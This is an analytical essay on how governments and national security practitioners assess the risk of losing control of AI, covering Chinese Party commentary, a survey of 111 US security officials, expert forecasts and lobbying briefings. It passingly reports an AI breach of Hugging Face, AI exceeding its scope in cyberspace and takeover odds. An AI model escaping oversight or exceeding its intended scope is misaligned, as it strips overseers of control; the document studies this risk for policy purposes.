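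Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Sheehan's reading but cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing does not call for AI development to slow down. The Chinese term is also a little ambiguous, because some readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

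### How analysts weigh a Chinese text

The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, which officials read to learn the current Party line, but not everything in it carries the same authority. Analysts usually give most weight to laws, documents from the Party's leadership and the cabinet, and Xi Jinping's speeches. They give less to editorials in the main Party newspapers, less again to signed commentary, and least to an academic writing in a personal capacity. Xi uses his articles in *Qiushi* to instruct officials, while other contributors may explain his policy or test how people react to an idea.

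The November essay is signed "Qing Yuan", with no post or institution given. Party outlets often publish team-written commentaries under pen names, so Qing Yuan may not be a real person. The essay is therefore weaker evidence of policy than the same words from Xi or a minister would be.

Analysts also compare texts to see which phrases recur. Zhong in July and Qing in November used the same Chinese sentence, which called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Both were explaining Xi's July speech at a conference in Shanghai, and they probably took the wording from the speech or from guidance based on it. Human control looks like an established part of the Party's position, but the warning about human survival is less established. Zhong mentioned such a threat only when reporting Elon Musk's opinion, and neither writer quoted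 Xi mentioning it, so Qing's warning may go beyond what the leadership has endorsed.

The journal's editors stood by the passage, however. Qiushi's website (求是网) printed it again on 27 November in a shorter piece, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). A repeat by the same publisher is modest evidence. Analysts would learn more if the phrase appeared in a speech by Xi or in the AI legislation that the planning agency has promised.

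### Policy or diplomacy

There are good reasons to suspect that these statements are partly meant for foreign audiences. *Qiushi* published the essay three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, where, according to Trump, the two agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI. Qing also cited the danger to argue for things that China wants anyway, including a larger role for the United Nations and an end to American export controls. Zhong blamed the Hugging Face breach on the American preference for letting the market lead. The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, a study of the Party's approach to AI, discusses "international signaling on AI safety" alongside efforts to help Chinese technology companies expand abroad.

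Qing's recommendations also fall well short of the warning. Qing suggested that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it would do little about loss of control in the meantime. If models are starting to escape human control, one might expect a proposal for joint testing or for limits on the most dangerous research. Chinese companies are also openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs notes that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

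However, *Qiushi* would be a strange place for a message meant only for Washington, because its main readers are Chinese officials, who might act on what they read. The standards committee had also described AI seizing control two years before the Shenzhen meeting. A government can believe a danger is real and still use it in negotiations, as the United States did with nuclear proliferation. The best evidence would be China accepting a disadvantage to reduce the risk, such as regulators delaying a Chinese model because it failed a test for loss of control. Until something like that happens, the statements show that Chinese officials are allowed to discuss the subject, but very little about what they would give up to prevent a loss of control.

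### Who may speak, and from where

In Washington, how freely officials can raise loss of control depends heavily on the president. Gabbard spoke of it in March 2026 without apparent difficulty. In September, after AI company leaders and employees had called for more regulation, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and Vance compared the companies' request to a Trojan horse, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. In November Trump was talking about guardrails himself, so an official who had stayed silent in September to be safe could reasonably have spoken up then.

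British officials have been more consistent than American officials. Under a Labour government, the head of MI5 and government scientists have both publicly raised the risk of losing control of AI, and that government has kept the AI institute set up by a Conservative prime minister. In China, the Communist Party has plainly allowed discussion of this risk, but Chinese statements are harder to interpret because foreign readers see the views the Party allows and rarely hear from officials who disagree.

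Responsibility for AI risk is also clearest in Britain. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which keeps the government's AI risk register, and the security agencies help. In the United States, the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy and the NSA share the testing. In China, a standards committee handles the technical guidance, a planning agency handles the promised standards and the foreign ministry handles the diplomacy. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these Chinese bodies could stop a dangerous model.

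The difference is widest for scientists. Britain's AISI employs scientists who say in signed publications that alignment is unsolved. Chinese scientists also work close to the state. Academics and government experts lead study sessions for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates reports of these sessions, says the choice of topic can show what the leaders consider important. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence, lists people from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a state standards institute alongside university scholars. A Chinese expert may therefore be more likely than an American one to be heard by national leaders, but less free to say publicly that those leaders are wrong.

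In the United States, Paul Christiano ran safety work at the government's AI testing agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He was speaking only for himself, so an American official persuaded by the lectures could cite them as the view of a former head of safety at a government agency, but not as the agency's view.

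## What do national security practitioners themselves believe?

Serving officials rarely publish their own estimates of AI risk, so outsiders usually have to guess at them from agency documents. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) confidentially surveyed 111 people with experience of American national security. Their median estimate was a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. The intelligence agencies' public threat assessment, published about six weeks before the survey began, gave no figure for that danger.

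### Who answered

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the survey with support from its partner, the Future of Life Institute. IST's staff sent 350 invitations to people they found through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. Most respondents answered more than 70 questions online, and 16 answered in interviews. IST collected the answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026, finishing days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

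Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked or were working in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of this group had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department, a third in the White House and its offices, and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Some had been under secretaries or generals. The remaining respondents were academics, technologists and private-sector specialists who work closely with the security establishment.

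### What they said

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe their questions but do not print the questionnaire, so the table follows their descriptions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% said 10% or more |
| Likelihood of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% said 10% or more; most gave less, commonly 1% to just under 5% |
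| Likelihood of human extinction from AI within 50 years | More than half said below 1% |
| How much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Year in which AGI-like systems emerge | Median 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |

On the scale that American intelligence analysts use, a 33% chance is "unlikely". The 87% of respondents who gave loss of control at least a 10% chance include some whose answers would count as "very unlikely" on that scale. The answers also clustered at both ends, so few were near the median. About a quarter of respondents gave 15% or less, and about a quarter gave 75% or more.

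Some accounts of the survey made respondents sound surer than they were. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But by her own figures, the median respondent thought it twice as likely that people would stay in control. A trade press article, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), was more careful and put the 10% threshold in its headline.

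Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, still ranked first when respondents picked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, with 72% including it. Automated disinformation came next with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding decisions to AI tied on 39%. Officials have accepted these risks in close to the same order since 2023. A respondent could give loss of control a one-in-three chance and still rank misuse first, because hackers already use AI and most of these people have spent their careers defending the country against adversaries.

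A few respondents rejected the questions about AGI altogether. They argued in written comments that the concept is a poor guide to policy and that companies redefine it to attract investment. Twenty respondents said that AGI would never lead to superintelligence.

### Why loss of control and catastrophe are different quantities

The same people gave loss of control a median of 33% and mostly put catastrophe below 10%, but the two questions cover different events. The question about loss of control covers the next ten years and sets no minimum harm, so a harmless escape from a test would count. The question about catastrophe covers the period to 2050 and requires more than 10 million deaths. It includes any disaster that AI causes, even one that a person starts on purpose, such as a terrorist's engineered pandemic, which would not count as loss of control.

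Suppose one respondent puts the chance of loss of control at 33% and the chance of catastrophe at 3%. To be consistent, that respondent must believe that at most about one in eleven losses of control would lead to catastrophe, and presumably fewer, since misuse would account for some of the 3%. The respondent must therefore expect nearly all losses of control to end without catastrophe, perhaps because people would shut the system down or because its goals would not be very harmful.

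The 33% is also hard for an emergency planner to use because it doesn't specify severity. If the danger stays constant, 33% over ten years becomes 18% over five, which falls in band 4 of Britain's likelihood scale. But the impact could be anything from 1 to 5, so the risk could belong almost anywhere in that row of the grid.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define AGI-like systems but not "outside human control", so respondents may have applied any definition of loss of control, from the loosest to the strictest. They may also have been thinking of a slow handover, like the respondent who worried about "what human skills atrophied" as people relied on AI. Some of the spread between 15% and 75% therefore probably comes from different interpretations of the phrase, but it is impossible to tell how much.

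### The 61% who saw too much risk

The survey asked people to estimate the risk of catastrophe and to give the highest risk they think society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. The most striking result is that 61% of them put the risk at or above their own limit. About 25 people (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) put both in the same range, and 22 (39%) put the risk in a lower range.

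Because respondents chose ranges instead of exact figures, the nine people who chose the same range for both questions are hard to classify. Someone who chose 1% to 5% both times might believe the risk is 2% and the limit 4%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe the second question in two ways, as the most risk society should accept and as the level at which pursuing AI leadership becomes unacceptable. On the second reading, a tie would mean the risk is already too high.

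The safest summary is that 45% of those who answered both questions (34 people) clearly thought the risk too high. The report's foreword attributes the result to "a majority of respondents", but 34 is less than a third of the 111 respondents. The heading of one chart makes the even stronger claim that most experts put the risk above their limit.

Even so, about 25 people with this sort of background thought the chance of AI killing 10 million people was higher than society should tolerate. That is a stronger statement than any American agency had made by then.

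### How far the sample can be trusted

IST did not draw a random sample, and it acknowledges that people who already regard AI as important are probably over-represented. More than 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Reiner, IST's chief executive, presented this at the launch as a strength, because these people deal with the technology and make decisions about it. They do know more about AI than most officials, but people who worry about AI are more likely to choose such jobs, and those who hold them have a professional interest in the subject being important. The results may therefore be a poor guide to what a typical colonel or diplomat thinks.

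The 239 people who were invited but did not finish the survey may also have been less worried. If all 111 respondents answered the question about loss of control, about 97 of them (87%) gave 10% or more. If all 239 others had given a lower figure, the share would fall to 28%. That assumption is extreme, and 28% would still be a lot of people for a danger that official documents barely mention. But this calculation does not correct for IST's choice of whom to invite.

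The Future of Life Institute's role gives a sceptic another reason for doubt. The institute published the 2023 pause letter and hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. An official who disliked those campaigns may have ignored the invitation. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some of the results would be awkward for a campaigner, such as the majority who put the chance of extinction below 1%. This is decent evidence that nobody steered the answers, but little evidence about who declined to take part. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, took part in the launch. According to Mauro, he asked for talks with China and better cyber defences for small operators such as rural power companies, but not for a pause.

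The paper lists other limitations. All the respondents were based in the United States. Sixteen spoke to an interviewer, which may have led them to give more responsible-sounding answers, though the paper says this probably did not change the overall results. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. Misuse led disinformation by 21 points, so order alone probably does not explain its first place. Anthropic also released a powerful new model, Claude Mythos 5, midway through the survey, so people who answered in July had seen more than those who answered in May.

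The respondents were not all comfortable with probabilities either. They gave an early, a middle and a late date for the arrival of AGI and superintelligence. Seventeen gave dates in an impossible order, and two more appear to have reversed the labels. They may only have been hurrying through a long questionnaire, but either way an exact figure such as 33% deserves less weight than the broader finding that most respondents thought loss of control was a real possibility.

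### How other groups compare

Surveys of other officials are only roughly comparable with IST's, because their questions were different. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The sampling was much better than IST's, but the main questions did not cover the probability of loss of control or catastrophe. Across both years, 56% expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely, while 24% did not know. A similar share of IST's respondents (54%) expected AI to raise the narrower risk of escalation between the United States and China.

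More than half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Yet support for regulating it rose from 56% in the survey before ChatGPT's release to 74% in the one after, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. This suggests that officials beyond the specialists IST might know are also concerned about AI, although local officials were thinking mostly of surveillance, misinformation and jobs.

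State legislators had similar worries even before ChatGPT. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. Of these, 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% wanted to start regulating right away. The published questionnaire covers autonomous weapons but never mentions loss of control. Among Democrats, 65% thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with only 29% of Republicans.

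AI experts are a better comparison for the probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025, and showed them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, and gave 18 of them a chance of 10% or more if governments and companies took no new precautions. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks among their three main concerns, which fits IST's finding on misuse. The two studies are not fully independent, because Tkeshelashvili is an author of both.

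Those estimates look far more alarming than the practitioners', but Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. In its survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

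| Survey | Respondents | Harm in question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI experts, 2025 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm within five years, from weapons and cyberattacks | Mean 21% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Security practitioners, 2026 | 10 million deaths before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
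| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | Deaths of over a tenth of humanity by 2050 | Median 1% to 5% |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 80 times IST's threshold. A smaller catastrophe should be more likely than a larger one, yet the practitioners commonly gave the smaller one about the same 1% to 5% that AI experts gave the larger one. This suggests that the practitioners are no more alarmed than AI experts and may be somewhat less so. Their answers are therefore harder to dismiss as those of an unusually frightened sample, though the two surveys asked their questions differently. Two of the institute's researchers also co-wrote IST's report.

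### Why private estimates and official policy differ

In the foreword to IST's report, Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, say that security practitioners have already judged AI largely correctly but that their institutions have failed to act on that judgement. They call this gap "the finding underneath all other findings". They named their project partly after the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

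However, the respondents disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical. They were also divided over AI development, with 38% wanting to balance speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. The last group could probably accept Hegseth's preference for speed.

The gap is clearer on the two uses of AI that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. In IST's survey, 56% wanted to ban AI from using lethal force without human authorisation, and 52% wanted to ban its use in mass surveillance. These majorities are narrow, but many of the respondents had worked at the Pentagon. Practitioners and politicians were closer on nuclear weapons. Almost all respondents (96%) said a human must make any decision to use them, and in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide on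 a launch.

The survey's sample probably exaggerates the gap between practitioners' views and those in their agencies' documents. IST surveyed people who work on AI, while the officials who approve a defence strategy spend most of their time on other things and may never have estimated the risk from AI. Rank could matter too, because a few political appointees set the policy and everyone else carries it out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could test this by comparing serving officials with former ones, and senior people with junior ones, but they do not report these groups' answers separately. If serving officials were less worried, there might be little gap, because the documents would reflect what they think.

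Officials who are worried about AI can still keep their estimates private because of their institutional duties. An officer who expects a loss of control still has to field the systems that the defence secretary orders. An intelligence analyst has to produce a text that colleagues and other agencies will accept, and a group whose estimates run from 15% to 75% will struggle to agree on a number. Leaving the number out is the easy compromise, which may be partly why the threat assessment gave none.

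Fear of China could lead an official to support fast AI development while believing that the danger is large. Suppose the chance of losing control is 33% if both countries race and 30% if only the United States slows down. An official might reasonably decide that a three-point reduction in risk is not worth falling behind a rival. Respondents took the rivalry seriously, ranking enemy AI eroding American technological superiority third among the risks of military AI. But the same reasoning favours limits that bind both sides, and 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, with only 10% against. Fear of China is therefore a better explanation for why they might reject a unilateral slowdown than for inaction.

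The respondents' answers most directly suggest a lack of means to deal with AI threats. Asked to choose the biggest gaps in American defences against these threats, 59% picked the speed of response and 48% picked legal and regulatory frameworks. In written comments, some said the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to rely on what the companies tell it. Others said there is no threshold or procedure for turning a warning sign of lost control into a decision. The report's summary presents this last point as the clear view of respondents, although the detailed findings suggest it came from a minority who commented.

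A smaller group of 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, considered what would happen if an AI system exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident that its operators could regain control, and 48% said that it would depend entirely on how the operators had set the system up.

Presidents and Congress have less excuse for lacking the means to act, because they can create a testing programme or an emergency procedure. Congress took a step in that direction when it ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, which could give officials at least one place to take a risk estimate.

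## What makes a warning about AI credible to an official?

Officials who cannot test a warning about AI themselves have to judge how much it should change their minds. A warning is evidence of a danger only if the source would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. Officials therefore learn very little from a source that would have been almost as likely to give the warning anyway, even if the source is sincere.

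### How far one warning should move an estimate

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that some danger from AI is real. When someone warns of the danger, the legislator should multiply those odds by the chance that this person would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real.

A campaigner might have a 90% chance of warning about a danger if it were real and an 80% chance if it were not. The ratio of these chances is 1.125, so the warning multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 19 by 1.125, giving a probability of 5.6%. The campaigner may be honest, and even right, but the estimate barely moves because someone who campaigns against AI would probably have been alarmed either way.

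An executive at an AI company has reasons to keep quiet, since a warning could frighten customers and attract regulators. Suppose the executive would speak up with a probability of 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. A warning would then raise the odds that the danger is real tenfold, so an official who had put the probability at 5% would raise it to about 34%.

But the legislator may suspect that the executive gains from alarm, perhaps because it makes the company's product sound powerful. The legislator would then think the executive more likely to give a warning even if there were no danger. If that probability is 0.4, the ratio is only 1.25, and the same warning raises the estimate to 6.2%.

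| Who might warn | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Executive with reason to stay silent | 0.5 | 0.05 | 34% | 2.7% |
| Executive who may gain from alarm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.2% | 4.2% |

If a campaigner warns about every new model, silence would change an official's estimate of the risk more than another warning would. Campaigners who sometimes say that a new model is less dangerous than they feared give officials useful information and probably make their own later warnings more credible.

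Even a slight suspicion about motives makes a warning much less persuasive. If the legislator sees a one-in-ten chance that the executive gains from alarm, the estimate after the warning is 24%, instead of 34% without suspicion. If the legislator thinks the chance is even, the estimate is about 10%.

Each extra warning of the same kind adds little. About 20 campaigners, each reaching a view independently, would be needed to move the legislator as far as one reluctant executive would. Campaigners who read the same papers and work with the same people are not independent, so the true number is higher.

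An official's initial estimate also matters. A legislator who started at 0.1% would reach only about 1% after the reluctant executive's warning, so two officials can trust a source equally and still disagree about whether to act.

These probabilities are invented, and few officials would do this calculation. But most arguments about credibility are ultimately about how likely the source would be to warn if nothing were wrong, which is the third column of the table.

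### Why a biased adviser can be useful

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert studied how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He showed that in some reasonable circumstances it makes more sense to favour sources that lean towards one's existing view than to favour neutral ones.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy. When advisers recommend the opposite of what their bias would suggest, they alert a leader to a problem in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. If a general who nearly always favours force advises against an attack, a president has good reason to think again. Similarly, a Pentagon official who wanted AI in the field as soon as possible would get colleagues' attention by calling a system too dangerous to use. Another warning from MIRI would not surprise them, because MIRI has warned about AI for so long.

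This reasoning also gives officials who favour rapid AI development a respectable excuse for listening mainly to enthusiasts, on the grounds that only an enthusiast's warning would tell them anything new. The excuse holds only if enthusiasts would speak up when they saw a danger. If they could lose their jobs or contracts for giving a warning, they might keep quiet about a real danger, and officials would be wrongly reassured by their silence.

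Lupia (2004) summarises a theory he developed with Mathew McCubbins, in which a speaker can persuade listeners only if they believe that the speaker shares their interests and knows something they do not. The second condition fits the odds model, because someone who cannot tell whether a danger is real is equally likely to warn either way, so their ratio is one.

Outside pressures can make up for doubts about the speaker. Lupia lists the chance that someone will check the claim, a penalty for lying, and visible effort that requires the speaker to give something up. This explains why Parnas's resignation carried weight with people who had never met him. Lupia's theory is about voters choosing between two options, so applying it to officials requires a further assumption, though not a large one.

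Officials often have to choose between someone they trust and someone who knows more. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader with two advisers, one who is politically aligned but less informed and another who is better informed but more biased. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to stop consulting the aligned adviser, because this helps keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should drop the informed adviser instead.

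With AI, the better-informed and more biased adviser is usually a company. Officials find it hard to stop relying on it when nobody in government knows as much about its models. Government testers such as Britain's AISI partly solve this problem, but only for models they can access.

### The charge that AI companies want to be regulated

Some sceptics of AI warnings suspect company executives of seeking something like regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules that govern it written or enforced in its own interest. They may think large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which is close to what Vance argued in Paris. Others think executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. British lawmakers sometimes raised this second objection with García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, who calls it a fair concern in *What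 We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

AI companies try to shape their own regulation. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) described chief executives presenting sweeping policy ideas in April. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. In Britain, an assessment of ControlAI co-written by lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

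All this shows that the companies have access and want influence, but not that their warnings are insincere. Much of the industry's money has also backed AI development rather than warnings about it. García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes Silicon Valley companies and investors raising up to $200 million for the 2026 American elections, to unseat politicians they thought were not supportive enough of AI development. One company may, of course, want licences while another wants no rules at all. But the capture theory does not explain warnings from scientists with no stake in any AI company.

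An official can test the charge of regulatory capture by looking at what an executive proposes. Capture is a reasonable explanation if the largest companies could carry on as before while their smaller competitors had to get licences. It is a poor one if the executive asks for limits on the company's own biggest models, or for an outside body that could stop their release. Khan examined OpenAI's framework provision by provision, which takes longer than guessing at Altman's motives but is more likely to produce an answer.

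A self-interested warning can still be true. A locksmith who warns about burglars wants to sell locks, but there may be burglars in the area. The official should give the warning less weight and look for evidence that does not come from the company that issued it.

### What security officials say they want from experts

In 2011 the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch asked current and former senior officials how useful they found academic research. The survey covered the State Department, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, according to TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2011*. Of the 915 people they approached, 234 replied.

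*Which Methodologies Are Useful for Policy-Making?* (Esarey, 2014) reports that these officials found case studies more useful than statistical analysis, formal models or operations research. The gap between what scholars aspired to and what officials needed was widest at the top of government. It also tended to be wider among officials with more education, which suggests that they did not simply fail to understand the mathematics. Avey and Desch thought that people who know advanced methods appreciate their limits as well as their promise.

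LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) summed this up as showing that the more officials know about a subject, the less they believe experts. That goes too far, because Avey and Desch asked about kinds of research, not about whether experts were right. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* (Avey, Desch and colleagues, 2022), a later survey, found that officials in security, trade and development frequently engage with academic ideas.

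If the same preferences apply to AI, a detailed account of how OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face should interest a senior official more than a mathematical argument that advanced AI would seek power. This is an inference from a survey about international relations scholarship, though, and Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* notes that most of the respondents came from the Pentagon. Junior staff, who often read the research first, may have different preferences.

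Avey and Desch used a credibility signal themselves. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to two presidents, signed the letter inviting officials to take part in their survey. In *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) call his signature "indispensable" to the high response rate. It probably helped, but they did not send some officials an unsigned letter for comparison. The survey team again recruited well-known figures for the 2017 survey, including the former defence secretary Robert Gates (TRIP, 2018).

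### Two experiments on legislators

Few researchers have tested different messages on real lawmakers. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly chose what each office received. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. A third group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

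Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The difference is too small to show that stories work better. Ethical and economic themes did equally well, regardless of party. Offices were more responsive in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on a link and by webinar registration or attendance. These are signs of attention, and someone may click on a story without believing it. The percentages are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 134 would have responded to a story.

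The email about the organisation itself did worst, which is mildly discouraging for anyone who relies on credentials. But it linked only to a website, which may have been less tempting than a fact sheet or a news story. None of the examples Schiff and Schiff give concerns loss of control or extinction, and they sent the emails a year before ChatGPT came out.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, measured something closer to a decision. He describes the study in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a southern state who were interested in veterans' affairs, and prepared briefings on 16 bills. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random, with a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion.

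For every 20 legislators Zelizer briefed, one cosponsored a bill because of the briefing. Colleagues and voters can see who cosponsors a bill, so cosponsorship is better evidence of persuasion than a click. He repeated the experiment in 2016 and looked at legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. Their assistants sat in the same room and talked all day. Pooling the two years, he estimated that the effect on these office mates was about 60% as large as the effect on those he briefed.

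The bills were mostly popular ones about veterans, and Zelizer warns against applying the 60% to more contested subjects, where legislators already have more information and stronger views. Even for these bills, support did not always lead to a law. One bill would have stopped students in military training from running out of scholarship money before they graduated. It failed because of its cost, possibly around half a million dollars.

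Christian Fong of the University of Michigan, whom Grossmann also interviewed, found a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session because a seat had opened, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the new committee member about four more times during the session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so there was limited room for an increase. Members seem to rely on a colleague they usually agree with who has learned more about the subject, as one would expect from Lupia's two conditions.

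### Fifty to seventy meetings in Washington

The closest evidence on warnings about extinction comes from people who have given them. In May and June 2023 Akash, a researcher then working with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Akash and hath discuss how the meetings went in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

Akash got most of these meetings by emailing staff who did not know him. Most had no firm opinion and were glad to have someone answer basic questions, though he had expected some to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some were already worried, and they often said that they were pleased somebody else was thinking about the problem and that they had no plans to work on it themselves.

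Akash found it hard to tell how well he was doing because congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he paid more attention to what they did afterwards. Some introduced him to colleagues or sent him drafts, and he met two members of Congress this way. He counted about four staff members who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help with legislation, which is 6% to 8% of his meetings if each was with a different person.

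Many asked whether he had draft legislation, but he had none. He came to think that staff take a visitor more seriously if the visitor's proposal already looks like a short bill. He also regretted writing a policy paper of more than 20 pages, and halfway through the trip he began bringing a one-page summary.

He usually mentioned loss of control as one item on a longer list of dangers, so his good reception is weak evidence of how staff would have reacted to a meeting mainly about AI systems escaping human control.

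### ControlAI's briefings in Westminster

ControlAI has been much blunter. It asks British lawmakers to support a short public statement, which first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement then warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

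Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three agreed to support the statement publicly, although parliamentary staff had told her at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed up.

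ControlAI's one in three isn't directly comparable with Zelizer's one in 20. Zelizer compared briefed legislators with others and counted only the support his briefing had caused, while ControlAI counts everyone who signed, including any who already agreed and only needed to be asked. Lawmakers uninterested in AI could also ignore ControlAI's invitation, so its figure covers only those willing to give up 45 minutes.

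The assessment by lgonza gives a higher rate of 48.5% for lawmakers who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, and a total of 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. The assessment is sympathetic, since its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 supporters, so perhaps 40 or more of the 125 signed without a briefing. At most ten of these seem to have signed in response to emails from constituents, and some of the others probably followed colleagues.

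García Martínez thinks colleagues mattered a great deal. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because signing felt risky when nobody else had done it. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing her to others and meetings became easier to get. By early 2026 she felt the message was spreading faster and faster.

The number of signatures only partly supports this. ControlAI had about 23 supporters by mid-May 2025, a third of 70. It passed 100 in December, according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, a gain of about 11 a month. From then until May 2026 it gained about five a month. ControlAI may have already reached the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade, or its staff may have turned from collecting signatures to other work. The House of Lords held two debates in January, and in March a group of MPs proposed an amendment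 that ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by the time of lgonza's assessment.

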